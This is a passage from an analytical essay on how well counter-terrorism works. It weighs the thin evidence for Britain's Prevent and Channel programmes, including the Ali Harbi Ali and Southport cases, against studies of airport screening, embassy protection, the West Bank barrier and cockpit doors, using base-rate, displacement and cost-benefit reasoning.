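Anderson still calls it "beyond dispute" that Channel can divert some people from terrorism. He points to the large majority who leave without further concerns and to four anonymous cases, which his team checked against official files or with the mentors involved. He is probably right, since it would be odd if hundreds of people a year got help and none of them changed course. But here too, we don't know what the people in the four cases would have done without Channel, and the cases don't show how many people it diverts.

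Good outcomes may also reflect what practitioners call disguised compliance, in which a client says what his mentor wants to hear and a mentor or panel that hopes for progress believes him. Anderson regards such cases as well evidenced. The most committed clients have the most to hide, so a panel's closing assessment is likely to be least reliable for them, even though they are the most important to assess correctly.

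### Ali Harbi Ali and the Southport attacker

Ali Harbi Ali's school in London noticed a change in him and referred him to Prevent in 2014, when he was 18. The police passed the case on, and the Channel panel adopted him and arranged a mentor. These early steps went well, but Ali hid his real beliefs at his first meeting with the mentor. The police had commissioned more meetings, but none took place. Officials closed the case without dealing with what had caused the concern. Anderson describes many failings, including poor communication with the mentor. The case officer, who had come from traffic policing earlier that year, called the training "woeful".

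Ali bought a knife in 2016 and used it in October 2021 to kill Sir David Amess, a member of Parliament who was meeting constituents at a church in Essex. Ali had got an appointment by pretending to live in the area.

In the second case, Axel Rudakubana never received a mentor. His school referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, and the police closed the case each time. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* gives the lack of a clear ideology as the reason. After the first referral, an assessor had recommended gathering more information, and Anderson believes the police should have done so. In July 2024, Rudakubana, aged 17, murdered three girls at a children's dance workshop in Southport and injured many other people.

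Both cases are evidence that schools can spot people who turn out to be dangerous. The system failed later, in the parts that the police and the panels controlled. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026) accepts all of Anderson's recommendations and concedes that in such cases support was unavailable, badly delivered or insufficient.

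Neither case tests mentoring, though, since Ali had one session and Rudakubana had none. Anderson doubts that a faultless process would necessarily have uncovered how far Ali had gone, let alone stopped a murder seven years later. Even under today's rules, the required reviews would have ended years before the attack. The two cases also can't show how often Prevent fails. Investigators looked at them because they ended in murder, and there is no public inquiry into people whom Prevent handled just as badly but who never hurt anyone.

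The cases bear on a dispute about who Prevent is for. Shawcross wanted it to concentrate on ideology. He knew of no terrorist attack in Britain by someone whose ideology was mixed or unclear, and he doubted that referrals of such people were relevant to counter-terrorism. Anderson points out that this reasoning would include Ali in Prevent but exclude Rudakubana. He recommends making clear that the program covers people who are fascinated by extreme violence but have no fixed ideology.

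That seems right if the aim is to prevent killings of this kind, whatever the killer believes. But it means searching a much larger and vaguer group. In 2024-25, 56% of referrals involved no ideology, and panels adopted only 7% of those.

### Finding the few who would attack

Teachers and police officers are looking for something extremely rare, which creates a problem that better training can reduce but not remove. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the police receive referrals for 10,000 people, ten of whom would otherwise carry out an attack. Their test gives the right answer 90% of the time, both for future attackers and for everyone else.

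The test flags nine of the ten attackers. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 9,990 people, or 10%. The police now have 1,008 names, and more than 99% of those people would never have attacked anyone. If the test were right 99% of the time about harmless people, it would still flag about 100 of them alongside the nine attackers. Because the base rate of attackers is so low, even a small error rate among harmless people produces far more names than there are attackers to find. Assuming 90% accuracy is also optimistic. Anderson thinks only hindsight can reveal which of the people referred will turn to terrorism.

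The attackers on the list then have to accept help, and the help has to work. If 55% consented, the rate the Home Office recorded in 2024-25, about five of the nine would meet a mentor. If mentoring changed the minds of half of those, it would prevent two or three attacks and leave seven or eight. Preventing two attacks would be a very good result for a small program. But the public would see seven or eight attacks, all by people Prevent had known about, and would reasonably conclude that it had failed.

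How much harm the 999 mistakes do depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. A false alarm that leads to prison is a disaster, but one that leads to an offer of careers advice may do some good. This is the best argument for keeping Channel voluntary, even though dangerous people can then refuse to take part. Anderson similarly argues that a wider program produces more false positives and a more coercive one produces more resentment.

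The office of the Children's Commissioner for England found that 79% of the 4,715 referrals involving children in 2024-25 closed without progressing through the program. At least 65% of the cases that schools and colleges referred went back to education settings when they closed, so a teacher who asks for help with a frightening pupil will often get the case back. Some of these referrals probably shouldn't have been made, but Rudakubana's three referrals also closed early.

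### Discrimination and free expression

Critics have other objections besides the error rate. By design, Prevent collects information about people who haven't committed a crime, most of them young. The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism* reports campaigners' complaint that working in a "pre-criminal space" undermines the presumption of innocence. Others argue that Prevent singles out Muslims, treats peaceful religious expression as a warning sign, makes students afraid to speak in class, and damages trust in teachers and doctors. A United Nations expert warned in 2017 that the program was alienating parts of the population and so having "the opposite of its intended effect".

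In 2024, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination asked Britain to suspend the legal duty that Prevent places on schools and other public bodies. In August 2026, the committee graded the government's response "unsatisfactory", according to Prevent Watch's *UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination grades UK response* (2026).

Anderson takes some of these complaints seriously but thinks many are exaggerated. He says hostile campaign groups, UN bodies and academics often cite one another and don't always try to be balanced. The officials he met struck him as fair-minded, though he admits that what he saw was limited. On privacy, he notes that taking part in Channel doesn't show up on background checks for jobs. But the police keep referral records for six years after a case closes, sometimes longer, and can share information with the security service MI5 when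 national security requires it.

He responds to the charge of discrimination mainly with statistics. Concerns about Islamist extremism made up 13% of referrals in 2023-24 and have since fallen to 8%, while the extreme right accounts for about 20%. Yet Islamists carried out 67% of terrorist attacks in Britain from 2018 to 2023. If teachers and nurses were reporting Muslims indiscriminately, we would expect the Islamist share of referrals to be higher.

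This is decent evidence against the strongest version of the charge, but it isn't conclusive. Muslims are a small minority in Britain, so 8% of referrals could be more than their share of the population, and some cases recorded under other headings may also involve Muslims. The figures also can't measure a chilling effect, because a pupil who decides not to ask about Palestine in class isn't referred for it. The evaluations of surveillance-based programs described earlier did report self-censorship.

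Anderson also cites an independent 2020 survey which found that British Muslims were about as worried about Islamist extremism as the general public (63% against 67%). Among the Muslims surveyed, 56% had never heard of Prevent. After researchers described it neutrally, 80% supported it (47% outright and 33% with reservations), compared with 85% of the general public. When asked who should be involved in preventing extremism, British Muslims ranked religious groups first and the police and security services second.

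The survey is evidence against the claim that most British Muslims reject the program. But people can approve of a neutral description of the program without trusting it in practice, and a policy with broad support can still frighten the people it affects most directly. Anderson accepts that mistrust, justified or not, can discourage people from speaking freely and make Prevent less effective. Because Prevent depends on referrals and consent, this is a practical weakness as well as a civil-liberties problem.

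## How well does hardening targets work?

Airport screening is probably the best-documented success in counter-terrorism. Hijackings of flights from US airports peaked at 39 in 1969 and fell to two in 1973, the year the United States began screening every passenger. The evidence for other kinds of hardening is weaker, and some attackers may have moved to other kinds of violence. Still, a checkpoint avoids two of Prevent's main difficulties, because it works without anyone reporting the attacker and without his consent.

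### The hijacking wave

Until the mid-1960s, the world never had more than ten hijackings in a year. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) traced later hijackings in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, using a database of 1,101 attempts. In 1968 there were 20 attempts on flights from US airports and 15 elsewhere. Attempts outside the United States peaked at 64 in 1970.

Few of these hijackers were terrorists. Of the 826 attempts up to 1985 that the researchers analyzed, only 123 had a terrorist purpose, and about a third were diversions to Cuba. Other hijackers wanted money. In November 1971 a man known as D.B. Cooper threatened to blow up an airliner, collected $200,000 and escaped by parachute, and a series of extortion hijackings followed. US policy was not to physically resist hijackers bound for Cuba, because officials thought cooperation was least likely to get people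 hurt.

Governments then introduced several measures in less than two and a half years:

- October 1970: Cuba made hijacking a crime.
- January 1972: US regulators ordered airlines to screen passengers more tightly, but let them choose the method, which could be a behavioral profile.
- August 1972: Airlines had to search anyone who fit the profile before letting them board.
- January 1973: US airports installed metal detectors, and airlines began searching all passengers and their hand luggage.
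- February 1973: The United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and regulators required police officers at every checkpoint.

That spring, Time's *American Notes* reported that nobody had hijacked a domestic airliner in five months, although some detectors were sensitive enough to react to loose change and eyeglass hinges. Other countries gradually installed similar equipment, and hijackings outside the United States fell to 14 in 1975.

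Screening didn't end hijacking. Flights from US airports had 20 hijackings in 1980 and 21 in 1983, then none for eight years starting in 1992. Worldwide, there were five or fewer a year from 2009 into 2023, according to Recommend's *In 2023, Airline Hijackings Are More Fiction Than Fact* (2023), an article on a travel trade site.

To estimate how many hijackings screening prevented, the economist William Landes projected forward the pattern up to 1972, assuming no universal screening and no change in a hijacker's chance of being caught. As Dugan and colleagues report, he concluded that there would have been 41 to 67 more US hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place. His estimate implies a reduction of roughly 80% or more.

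Screening may not be the only reason hijackings fell. Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* also shows that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976 and that courts gave those sentenced from 1972 to 1974 almost 30 years on average. Imitation complicates the forecast too. Dugan and colleagues found that new attempts came faster after a cluster of successful ones. By preventing successful hijackings, screening may therefore have prevented some copycat attempts, but a wave that depends on imitation might also have faded without screening.

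### Did terrorists respond like other hijackers?

A defense that stops hijackers who want free passage to Havana might not stop those willing to die. Dugan and colleagues tested this by measuring how quickly one hijacking attempt followed another, before and after each new policy. They treated the measures of January and February 1973 as one policy because the dates were too close together to separate the effects. The percentages below are converted from their estimates.

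| Hijackings | Attempts analyzed | Change in the rate of attempts after early 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | 61% lower |
| From US airports | 265 | 80% lower |
| From other countries | 556 | 48% lower |
| Non-terrorist | 700 | 63% lower |
| Terrorist | 123 | 47% lower, not statistically significant |

The data don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that the policies reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones. The best estimate is that terrorist hijackings fell by almost half, but with only 123 cases, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of about a sixth. The difference between terrorists and other hijackers could also easily be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge.

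Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where metal detectors were introduced first. Most terrorists boarded planes in countries that introduced screening later, so comparing terrorist hijackings before and after February 1973 is a poor test of its effect. The study does not settle whether metal detectors deterred terrorists.

Neither the tighter screening of January 1972 nor the profile-based searches of that August had a detectable effect on hijackings from US airports. Dugan and colleagues suggest that metal detectors and police were more visible to would-be hijackers. Another possibility is that profiling, unlike searching everyone, requires someone to pick out the rare hijacker from a crowd. Prevent has the same problem. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because five months is a short trial for the August rule.

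### The attacks that increased

A researcher who counted only hijackings would miss a group's switch from hijacking to kidnapping. Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) accounts for such switches by modeling several types of international terrorist attack together, using quarterly counts from 1968 to 1988.

Their method uses a vector autoregression, in which the number of attacks of each type depends on the recent numbers of every type. This quarter's kidnappings, for example, can depend on last quarter's hijackings as well as last quarter's kidnappings. The method also includes a variable for each policy, set to zero before the policy began and to one afterward. The variable's coefficient estimates how much each type of attack changed after the policy began, beyond what past attacks explain.

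After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell. But kidnappings and assassinations rose, and so did barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Enders and Sandler interpret this as substitution, meaning that when one kind of attack becomes harder, terrorists do more of the others. However, their method can't separate the effect of metal detectors from that of anything else that changed around the start of 1973 and lasted. If terrorist groups were growing for other reasons, part of the rise in other attacks could be due to that growth rather than substitution.

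For *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 studies on terrorism. They found only seven that evaluated a counter-terrorism measure with at least moderate rigor, and described this as an almost complete absence of evaluation research. Hardening therefore has a better record than counter-radicalization mainly because of a handful of studies, most of them about airports.

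Five of the seven studies covered airport security. Across them, hijackings fell by an average of 6.25 per period, which was usually a quarter of a year. The plausible range is a drop of about three to nine. Because this is a number of hijackings, it can't be compared with the effects in studies of counter-narratives, which are measured in standard deviations. Attacks other than hijackings rose by an average of 6.75. When the reviewers combined all the findings, the average change was −0.96, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

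The combined figure gives a hijacking, a bombing and a kidnapping equal weight, so we can't conclude from it that metal detectors achieved nothing. The 6.75 is also an average over overlapping categories, such as bombings and attacks that killed someone, rather than a count of extra attacks.

The five studies are also not fully independent, because Enders, Sandler or their co-author Cauley worked on four of them, and all four used versions of the same chronology of attacks. Lum and colleagues warn that their averages are only illustrative. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention practices, rates airport screening "Promising" but cautions that the data are too old to be much use for judging airports today.

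The detectors prevented six hijackings a quarter, or about 25 a year. Dugan and colleagues counted only 123 terrorist hijackings in almost four decades, so most of the prevented hijackings must have been by people the researchers wouldn't have called terrorists. The best evidence for hardening therefore comes mainly from people who wanted transport, asylum or money, and who may have been easier to discourage than committed terrorists.

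### Embassies

Starting in the mid-1970s, governments also strengthened embassies and gave diplomats more protection. Lum and colleagues found an average change of −0.45 attacks per period, too small to distinguish from zero, and concluded that these measures didn't appear to work.

The average may hide two opposite effects. Enders and Sandler found that stronger embassies led to fewer barricade missions in the long run but more assassinations. That makes sense, because a thicker wall protects an ambassador at work but not on the drive home. His attackers can choose when and where to strike, whereas an airline passenger must go through the terminal to reach the plane.

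### The West Bank barrier

Israel began building a barrier along and inside the West Bank in 2002, during a wave of suicide bombings. It is mostly fencing with sensors, with patrol roads, checkpoints and some stretches of concrete wall. By the end of 2009, almost 500 kilometers were in operation.

*The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016) examined 17,706 Palestinian attacks recorded by Israel's security agency from 1999 to 2011. Suicide bombings in Israel had become rare by early 2005, when half the West Bank barrier was complete, and fell to zero in the last years of the study. From 2002 to 2006, they made up less than 5% of attacks in Israel but caused more than half the deaths.

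Most sections of the barrier saw lasting declines in other attacks, but attacks increased around Jerusalem, especially stabbings and attacks with Molotov cocktails. Many Palestinians live on each side of the barrier there, and attackers can easily get a kitchen knife or a bottle of gasoline without passing a checkpoint.

Suicide bombings did fall, but it's hard to say how much of the drop the barrier caused. Attacks began to fall before any section was in operation, and they fell about as much on the Palestinian side as on the Israeli side. Perry and colleagues attribute this pattern to anticipation, discouragement, and patrols and intelligence work that the barrier made easier. But one would expect the same pattern if something else caused the drop. One possible cause is the large operations that the Israeli army launched in West Bank cities in the spring of 2002, just as construction was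 about to start.

The authors reply that secret intelligence records, which the agency let them examine, showed no decline in planned attacks, so the attackers hadn't lost interest. They add that the number of police officers grew only modestly, and that the steep fall in attacks came well before the ceasefire of 2005. None of this is evidence against military raids and arrests as a cause of the fall, and the authors themselves say it would be a mistake to separate the barrier from the security operations around it.

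Their statistical estimates don't settle the matter either. The model implies about 185 fewer deaths a quarter in Israel once the barrier was complete, even though the average before construction was 17. The extreme spike of early 2002 probably inflated the estimate. The simple count of suicide bombings is better evidence, and it suggests that the barrier and the forces around it together made these attacks much harder to carry out.

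The barrier has also harmed people in ways an airport checkpoint doesn't. It has split towns, taken farmland and separated people from services, and almost none of the people affected ever planned an attack.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After September 11, 2001, the United States required airlines to install hardened cockpit doors and increased the number of air marshals, armed officers who fly among the passengers, from 33 to several thousand. Both measures are meant to stop an attacker who has already got through airport security.

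Stewart and Mueller (2008), in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, estimated that hardened cockpit doors cost $800,000 for each life they save and air marshals $180 million. US regulators usually consider $1 million to $10 million per life reasonable. According to an excerpt in Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), the doors reduce the risk by 16.67% for $40 million a year, and the marshals by 1.67% for $900 million.

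A later paper asks how often attackers would have to succeed for a measure to be worth its price. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013), Stewart and Mueller use this equation:

net benefit = (attacks per year without the measure × loss per attack × share of risk removed) − yearly cost

They assume that flying a hijacked airliner into a building would cause $50 billion in losses. Air marshals cost about $1.2 billion a year and reduce the risk by about 1%, which saves an average of $500 million for each attack that would otherwise succeed. The marshals would therefore break even only if there were 2.4 such attacks a year. The table compares them with two cheaper measures.

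| Measure | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier, closed whenever the cockpit door opens | $13.5 million | 5% | One in about 200 years |
| Pilots who carry guns | $22 million | 2% | One in about 45 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |

The marshals do badly because they are on so few planes, while every flight has a cockpit door. Stewart and Mueller assume that a marshal on board would almost certainly stop a hijacking, but that marshals are on only about 10% of the flights that matter.

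These percentages are judgments, because nobody has compared similar airlines with and without hardened doors, and attempts to repeat September 11 have been too rare to draw conclusions from. But the gap between the marshals and the cheap barriers is so wide that the ranking would hold even with large errors. Even if marshals removed twice as much risk and an attack cost twice as much, there would still have to be more than one attack every two years to justify them.

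Reinforced cockpit doors are inexpensive, but they have limits. They do nothing against a bomb in the cabin, and they also protect an attacker who is already in the cockpit, as the Germanwings crash of 2015 showed. Passengers are now another obstacle to hijackers. Before 2001, most hijackings ended with few deaths, so it made sense for passengers to sit still. On September 11, the people aboard the fourth plane learned what had happened to the other three and fought back, and later hijackers could expect passengers to do the same.

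### Where attackers go instead

Displacement can take forms other than switching to a railway station. The man in the hijacking example could fly from an airport with weaker security, wait until the guards relax, or give up on mass violence and kidnap a politician.

Criminologists distinguish displacement from adaptation, in which different offenders find a weakness in a defense years later. The standard example of adaptation is the September 11 hijackers, who defeated a screening system that was almost 30 years old. The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls in places that have no new protection, perhaps because offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends.

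Displacement of ordinary crime is less common in research than one might expect. Perry and colleagues cite a review of 102 studies that looked for it, in which 68 found none and 39 found a diffusion of benefits. This is probably because offenders depend on places and methods they know. When burglary gets harder in one neighborhood, a burglar who works there may commit fewer burglaries instead of learning a new neighborhood.

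Terrorists could be different because they are more determined and often belong to organizations that can plan. The main evidence is the increase in kidnappings and assassinations after 1973. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, which draws on attacks from 1970 to 2016, also found that militants use suicide attacks more often against well-protected targets and succeed with them more often. This suggests that some groups change their methods to get past a defense.

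Perry and colleagues, including Ronald Clarke, the criminologist who developed situational crime prevention, reject much of the case for substitution. They object that Enders and Sandler ignored how much attacks differ in the skills they require and the purposes they serve, and treated terrorist groups around the world as if they were closely connected. They also note that airliner bombings didn't rise when hijackings fell, although bombing a plane would seem the most obvious alternative. They found no sign that attacks moved to places where Israel hadn't yet built the West Bank barrier.

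The hijackers' motives support Clarke's side. Someone who wanted to hijack a plane to reach Cuba had no reason to switch to assassinating ambassadors when airports installed metal detectors, because an assassination wouldn't get him there. If most of the people deterred from hijacking had this motive, they can't account for most of the extra assassinations and kidnappings. Displacement is more plausible for the minority who were terrorists, but nobody has good separate figures for them.

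Even if attacks don't move, stronger security might also make them deadlier by leading groups to bring bigger bombs or more gunmen. Hsu and McDowall tested this with data on attacks against aviation and US diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001. They found that attacks on these targets did not become deadlier after security increased, according to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017). This addresses only part of the concern, because their figures would not include attacks that moved to unprotected targets.

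Two later studies looked at attacks on US targets abroad after September 11, when the United States was strengthening its defenses at home. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found no support for the idea that attackers shifted to Americans abroad. But *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), by the same team, found that the share of these attacks that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, the rise was 18 percentage points. The United States also fought two wars in this period, which makes it hard to attribute the change to airport security.

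### Counting the net gain

The number of displaced attacks matters less than the harm they do. A simple formula combines the two:

net gain = N(1 − dh)

N is the number of attacks that the defense prevents at the protected target, d is the share of these that attackers carry out elsewhere, and h is the harm of a displaced attack relative to the one it replaces. The answer is in units of the harm from one original attack.

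Suppose a checkpoint prevents ten hijackings, and four of the would-be hijackers attack railway stations instead. Then d is 0.4. If a station attack does half as much harm as a hijacking, the net harm prevented is 10 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5), or eight hijackings' worth. If a station attack does three times as much harm, the result is 10 × (1 − 0.4 × 3), or −2, so the checkpoint has increased total harm even though six of the ten attackers gave up.

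Hardening a target breaks even when the fraction of attacks it displaces, multiplied by the harm of the alternative attacks relative to the originals, equals one. Even if every attack is displaced, people can still be safer if the alternatives are much less harmful, which is roughly what happened where stabbings replaced suicide bombings. If the alternatives are far more harmful, displacing a few attacks can cancel the benefit.

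The estimated benefit of metal detectors depends heavily on why other attacks increased. If all 6.75 extra attacks in the 2006 review were displaced hijackings, d would be 6.75 divided by 6.25, or 1.08. The detectors would then have helped only if the new attacks did less than about 93% as much harm as a hijacking. That is doubtful, because an assassination always kills someone, and most hijackings of the period ended with few or no deaths. But if most of the hijackers who gave up had wanted a ride or a ransom, d was probably far below one and the detectors did a lot of good. This explanation fits the evidence on motives better.

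The formula leaves out the cost of the defense and its effect on imitators. Using it also requires an estimate of d, which is difficult to make when the displaced attacks could happen anywhere in the world and take any form.

### Protecting thousands of places

Every airline hijacker has to get onto a plane, so a government can concentrate its defenses on a few hundred airports. But a terrorist who wants to kill people in a crowd can choose among concert halls, markets, churches and restaurants, so protecting one of them may only lead him to attack another.

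Even a busy airport terminal is hard to protect at a reasonable price. *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2014) assessed measures such as vehicle searches, blast walls and bomb-sniffing dogs for the areas people can enter before screening. These cost $2.5 million to $60 million a year at a large airport, and the paper concluded that attacks would have to be much more likely than they are to justify the expense. From 1998 to 2011, terrorists attacked airports in the United States and Europe 20 times and killed 64 people. Terrorists may well attack somewhere, but the chance that they will attack any particular building is tiny.

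Britain has decided to protect such places anyway. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 is known as Martyn's Law, after Martyn Hett, one of the 22 people killed in the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. It covers places where at least 200 people can be expected at once. Their operators must have plans to get people out, bring them inside, lock the doors and warn everyone. Where 800 or more people can be expected, operators must also take reasonable steps to make an attack harder, for example by controlling who comes in. The government promised operators at least two years to prepare before the duties take effect.

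For smaller venues, the law is therefore closer to the Prepare part of CONTEST than to target hardening. Such plans have an advantage over barriers because they are unlikely to displace an attacker who doesn't know they exist. They are also cheap, as they need to be. Suppose there are 100,000 venues and one attack a year, which does £100 million of harm. Plans that halve that harm are worth £50 million a year, or £500 per venue, but plans that cut it by 5% are worth only £50 per venue, which might not pay for an afternoon of staff training.

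Official reviewers doubted that the government knew which of these was closer to the truth. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the government's estimates of what new rules will cost and achieve, rated the Home Office's assessment of a 2023 draft of the law "not fit for purpose". It objected, among other things, that the department had too little evidence that the requirements would work at small premises. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee also doubted that the burden on small venues was proportionate. The government later raised the threshold from 100 people to 200, so fewer places have to comply, but evidence that the requirements would work at small premises was still lacking.

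## Does the stronger evidence make hardening the better defense?

The stronger evidence makes hardening the better defense only in some cases. Airport screening deserves more confidence than any counter-radicalization program, but it was much easier to test, because hijackings were common and easy to count. Attacks by people who have been through Channel are so rare that researchers could study the program for decades without learning whether it prevents them. Cockpit doors are hard to test for the same reason, though people seldom doubt them because of it.

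### Unproven and disproven

People often treat a defense that nobody has tested well enough as if studies had shown that it doesn't work. After the National Audit Office said it was inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism, Prevent Watch (2026) wrote that there is "still no robust evidence that Prevent stops anyone from becoming a terrorist". That is fair, but it would be just as fair if Prevent stopped an attack every year, because no study so far could have detected such an effect.

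A program's record can be weak evidence of whether it works. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who join Channel would otherwise attack someone, and that mentoring, if it works, halves that risk. The chance that none of the 512 people who joined in 2023-24 will ever attack anyone is then 77% if mentoring works and 60% if it does nothing. No attacks would therefore be only slight evidence for the program, and a single attack would be only slight evidence against it.

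A study that finds no effect counts against a program only if the study would probably have detected a real effect. The job-training evaluation in Afghanistan was robust, so it is decent evidence that the training didn't moderate people's attitudes. The estimate for terrorist hijackings after 1973 was so imprecise that it provides almost no evidence either way.

Supporters of these programs make the opposite mistake. Anderson found a claim in Home Office slides that 90% of people left Channel in 2022-23 with a lower risk of radicalization, but the department couldn't tell him where the number came from. The Week, citing the Daily Express, reports that many of the British projects later judged ineffective had claimed success rates above 90% in their own evaluations.

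The table sorts some of the main claims about both kinds of defense.

| Claim | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger screening reduces hijackings | Shown to work | Large, sudden fall after early 1973 |
| Passenger screening reduces terrorism overall | Not tested well enough | Other attacks rose, for disputed reasons |
| Hardened cockpit doors stop hijackers | Not tested well enough | Too few attempts since 2001 |
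| Counter-narratives reduce hostility toward other groups | Shown to work, modestly | Randomized experiments, mostly on students |
| Job training in Afghanistan moderates attitudes | Probably doesn't work | A robust evaluation found no change |
| Channel prevents attacks | Not tested well enough | Rare outcome and no comparison group |

Hardening has stronger evidence than countering violent extremism (CVE) because its best-supported claim is about a serious crime, while CVE's is about answers to a questionnaire. This advantage is narrower than hardening's reputation suggests.

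### Why screening was easier to evaluate

Hijackings of US flights were so frequent that a large drop was easy to see. Every airport began screening all passengers in the same month, so researchers had a clear date for comparing hijackings before and after, although the agreement with Cuba a few weeks later makes the effect of screening harder to isolate. Every hijacker who boarded as a passenger had to pass through the same kind of doorway. Hijackings are also hard to miss or dispute, so the counts are fairly reliable.

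Channel has none of these advantages. According to Anderson, the government piloted it in 2007, extended it to the whole country in 2012 and gave it a legal basis in 2015. Prevent, which at first covered only Islamist terrorism, expanded in 2011 to other ideologies and nonviolent extremism. An evaluator could therefore treat any of several dates as the program's start.

The approximately 200 panels across Great Britain also work differently. Guidance recommends discussing each case for 30 minutes, but one panel that Anderson attended spent only ten. One client might see a theologian while another gets help with housing. Even a perfect study of Channel would average over many different treatments, and it would have to run for a long time, since Ali Harbi Ali committed murder seven years after his referral.

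*Evaluating Countering Violent Extremism Programming* (Fink, Romaniuk and Barakat, 2013) calls the underlying problem "measuring the negative", because a program succeeds when something doesn't happen. The disagreement over what CVE is for makes evaluation even harder, because the same program could succeed by one standard and fail by another.

Some of the difficulty in evaluating these programs is avoidable and can't be blamed on the rarity of terrorism. *A Systematic Literature Review of Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism* (Glazzard, Zeuthen and White, 2021), written for the Dutch foreign ministry, covers programs for young people, programs for former extremists and training for security forces. It found that most evaluations could establish only whether a project had carried out its planned activities. Many projects combined several kinds of help, so nobody could tell which part mattered.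 Some local organizations had adapted a youth program they were already running to qualify for counter-extremism money, which left evaluators without a clear start date.

Hardening is just as difficult to evaluate when it protects against something rare. If a village hall locks its door, nobody can measure how many attacks that prevents, because there would almost certainly have been none anyway. The evidence for hardening is stronger partly because hijacking was common around 1970, which made the effect of hardening easier to measure.

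### How many people a trial would need

The ideal test of Channel would assign willing people at random to get help or not, then count how many in each group carried out an attack. The number of people it needs depends on how common attacks are. The usual formula for each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who would attack without help and p₂ is the share who would attack with it. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, at which a useless program would have a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

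Nobody knows how many of these people would attack without help, so the rates here are invented. Suppose 1% would, and the program cuts that to 0.5%. A trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to detect the difference. Enrolling all 9,400 would take 18 years at 512 people a year, the number who joined Channel in 2023-24, and half of them would get no help. If the rate without help is 0.1% and the program again halves it, the trial would need about 47,000 people in each group and take more than 180 years to enroll them.

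Channel has grown since then. About 1,010 people a year now consent to support, based on figures in ASIS's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*. At that rate, the first trial would shorten to nine years and the second to 93. Researchers would then have to wait several more years to see what the last participants did.

The required number of participants grows so quickly because a trial's ability to detect an effect depends on the number of attacks. In both examples, the trial would have to include about 70 people who went on to attack, roughly 47 in the group that received no help and 23 in the group that did. No government would run a trial that had to wait for 70 terrorist attacks. Researchers could study hijacking because they had hundreds of attempts to analyze.

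The 1% rate is probably much too high. Prevent has supported nearly 6,000 people since 2015, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. If even 0.5% of them had later attacked someone, there would have been about 30 attackers, and after the uproar over Ali it is hard to believe that 30 would have gone unnoticed. A rate of 0.1% or less seems more realistic, and at that rate a conventional trial would not be feasible.

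### What Prevent would have to achieve

The break-even test that Stewart and Mueller applied to air marshals can be used on Prevent too. In its simplest form:

attacks that must be averted per year = yearly cost ÷ loss per attack

The Week puts Prevent's budget at £38.7 million in 2025-26. Assuming an attack costs £100 million, counting deaths, injuries and disruption, Prevent has to avert one about every 2.6 years to cover its budget. A bombing on the scale of Manchester Arena could easily cost more.

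The budget is also uncertain. The written answer to Parliament mentioned earlier projected £28.8 million for the same year, which would require one averted attack every three and a half years. But Anderson puts Prevent at roughly 3% of more than £3 billion, or at least £90 million, which would require almost one a year. These figures probably cover different things. Teachers, doctors and council staff also spend time on Prevent, and the National Audit Office wants the Home Office to learn more about what this costs local authorities and other partners.

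The auditors make the same argument informally when they call Prevent inexpensive compared with the cost of an attack. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but the break-even calculation uses no information about whether the program works. An ineffective program that also cost £38.7 million a year would have the same break-even point. The calculation also leaves out any harm that Prevent does, such as making Muslim pupils afraid to speak in class.

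Break-even analysis is more useful with a base rate. The next table assumes that 1,010 people are in Channel each year, that each person who isn't stopped carries out one attack costing £100 million, and that the rest of Prevent has no benefit.

| People in Channel who would otherwise attack | Number per year | Share that Channel must stop to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 38% |
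| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | More than 100%, so impossible |

If one in 100 of the people mentored is a future attacker, even rather poor mentoring would pay for itself, but at one in 10,000, perfect mentoring wouldn't unless an attack cost far more than £100 million. The case for Channel therefore depends as much on whether teachers and police find the right people as on how good the mentors are.

Hardened cockpit doors do better on the same test. Stewart and Mueller estimate that the doors cost $300 million to $500 million over ten years, or about $40 million a year. If an attack like those of September 11 causes the $50 billion loss used earlier, the doors would pay for themselves by averting one every 1,250 years. Stewart and Mueller's earlier estimate was that the doors remove about a sixth of the risk, so the doors are worth buying if an attack would otherwise succeed at least once every 200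 years or so.

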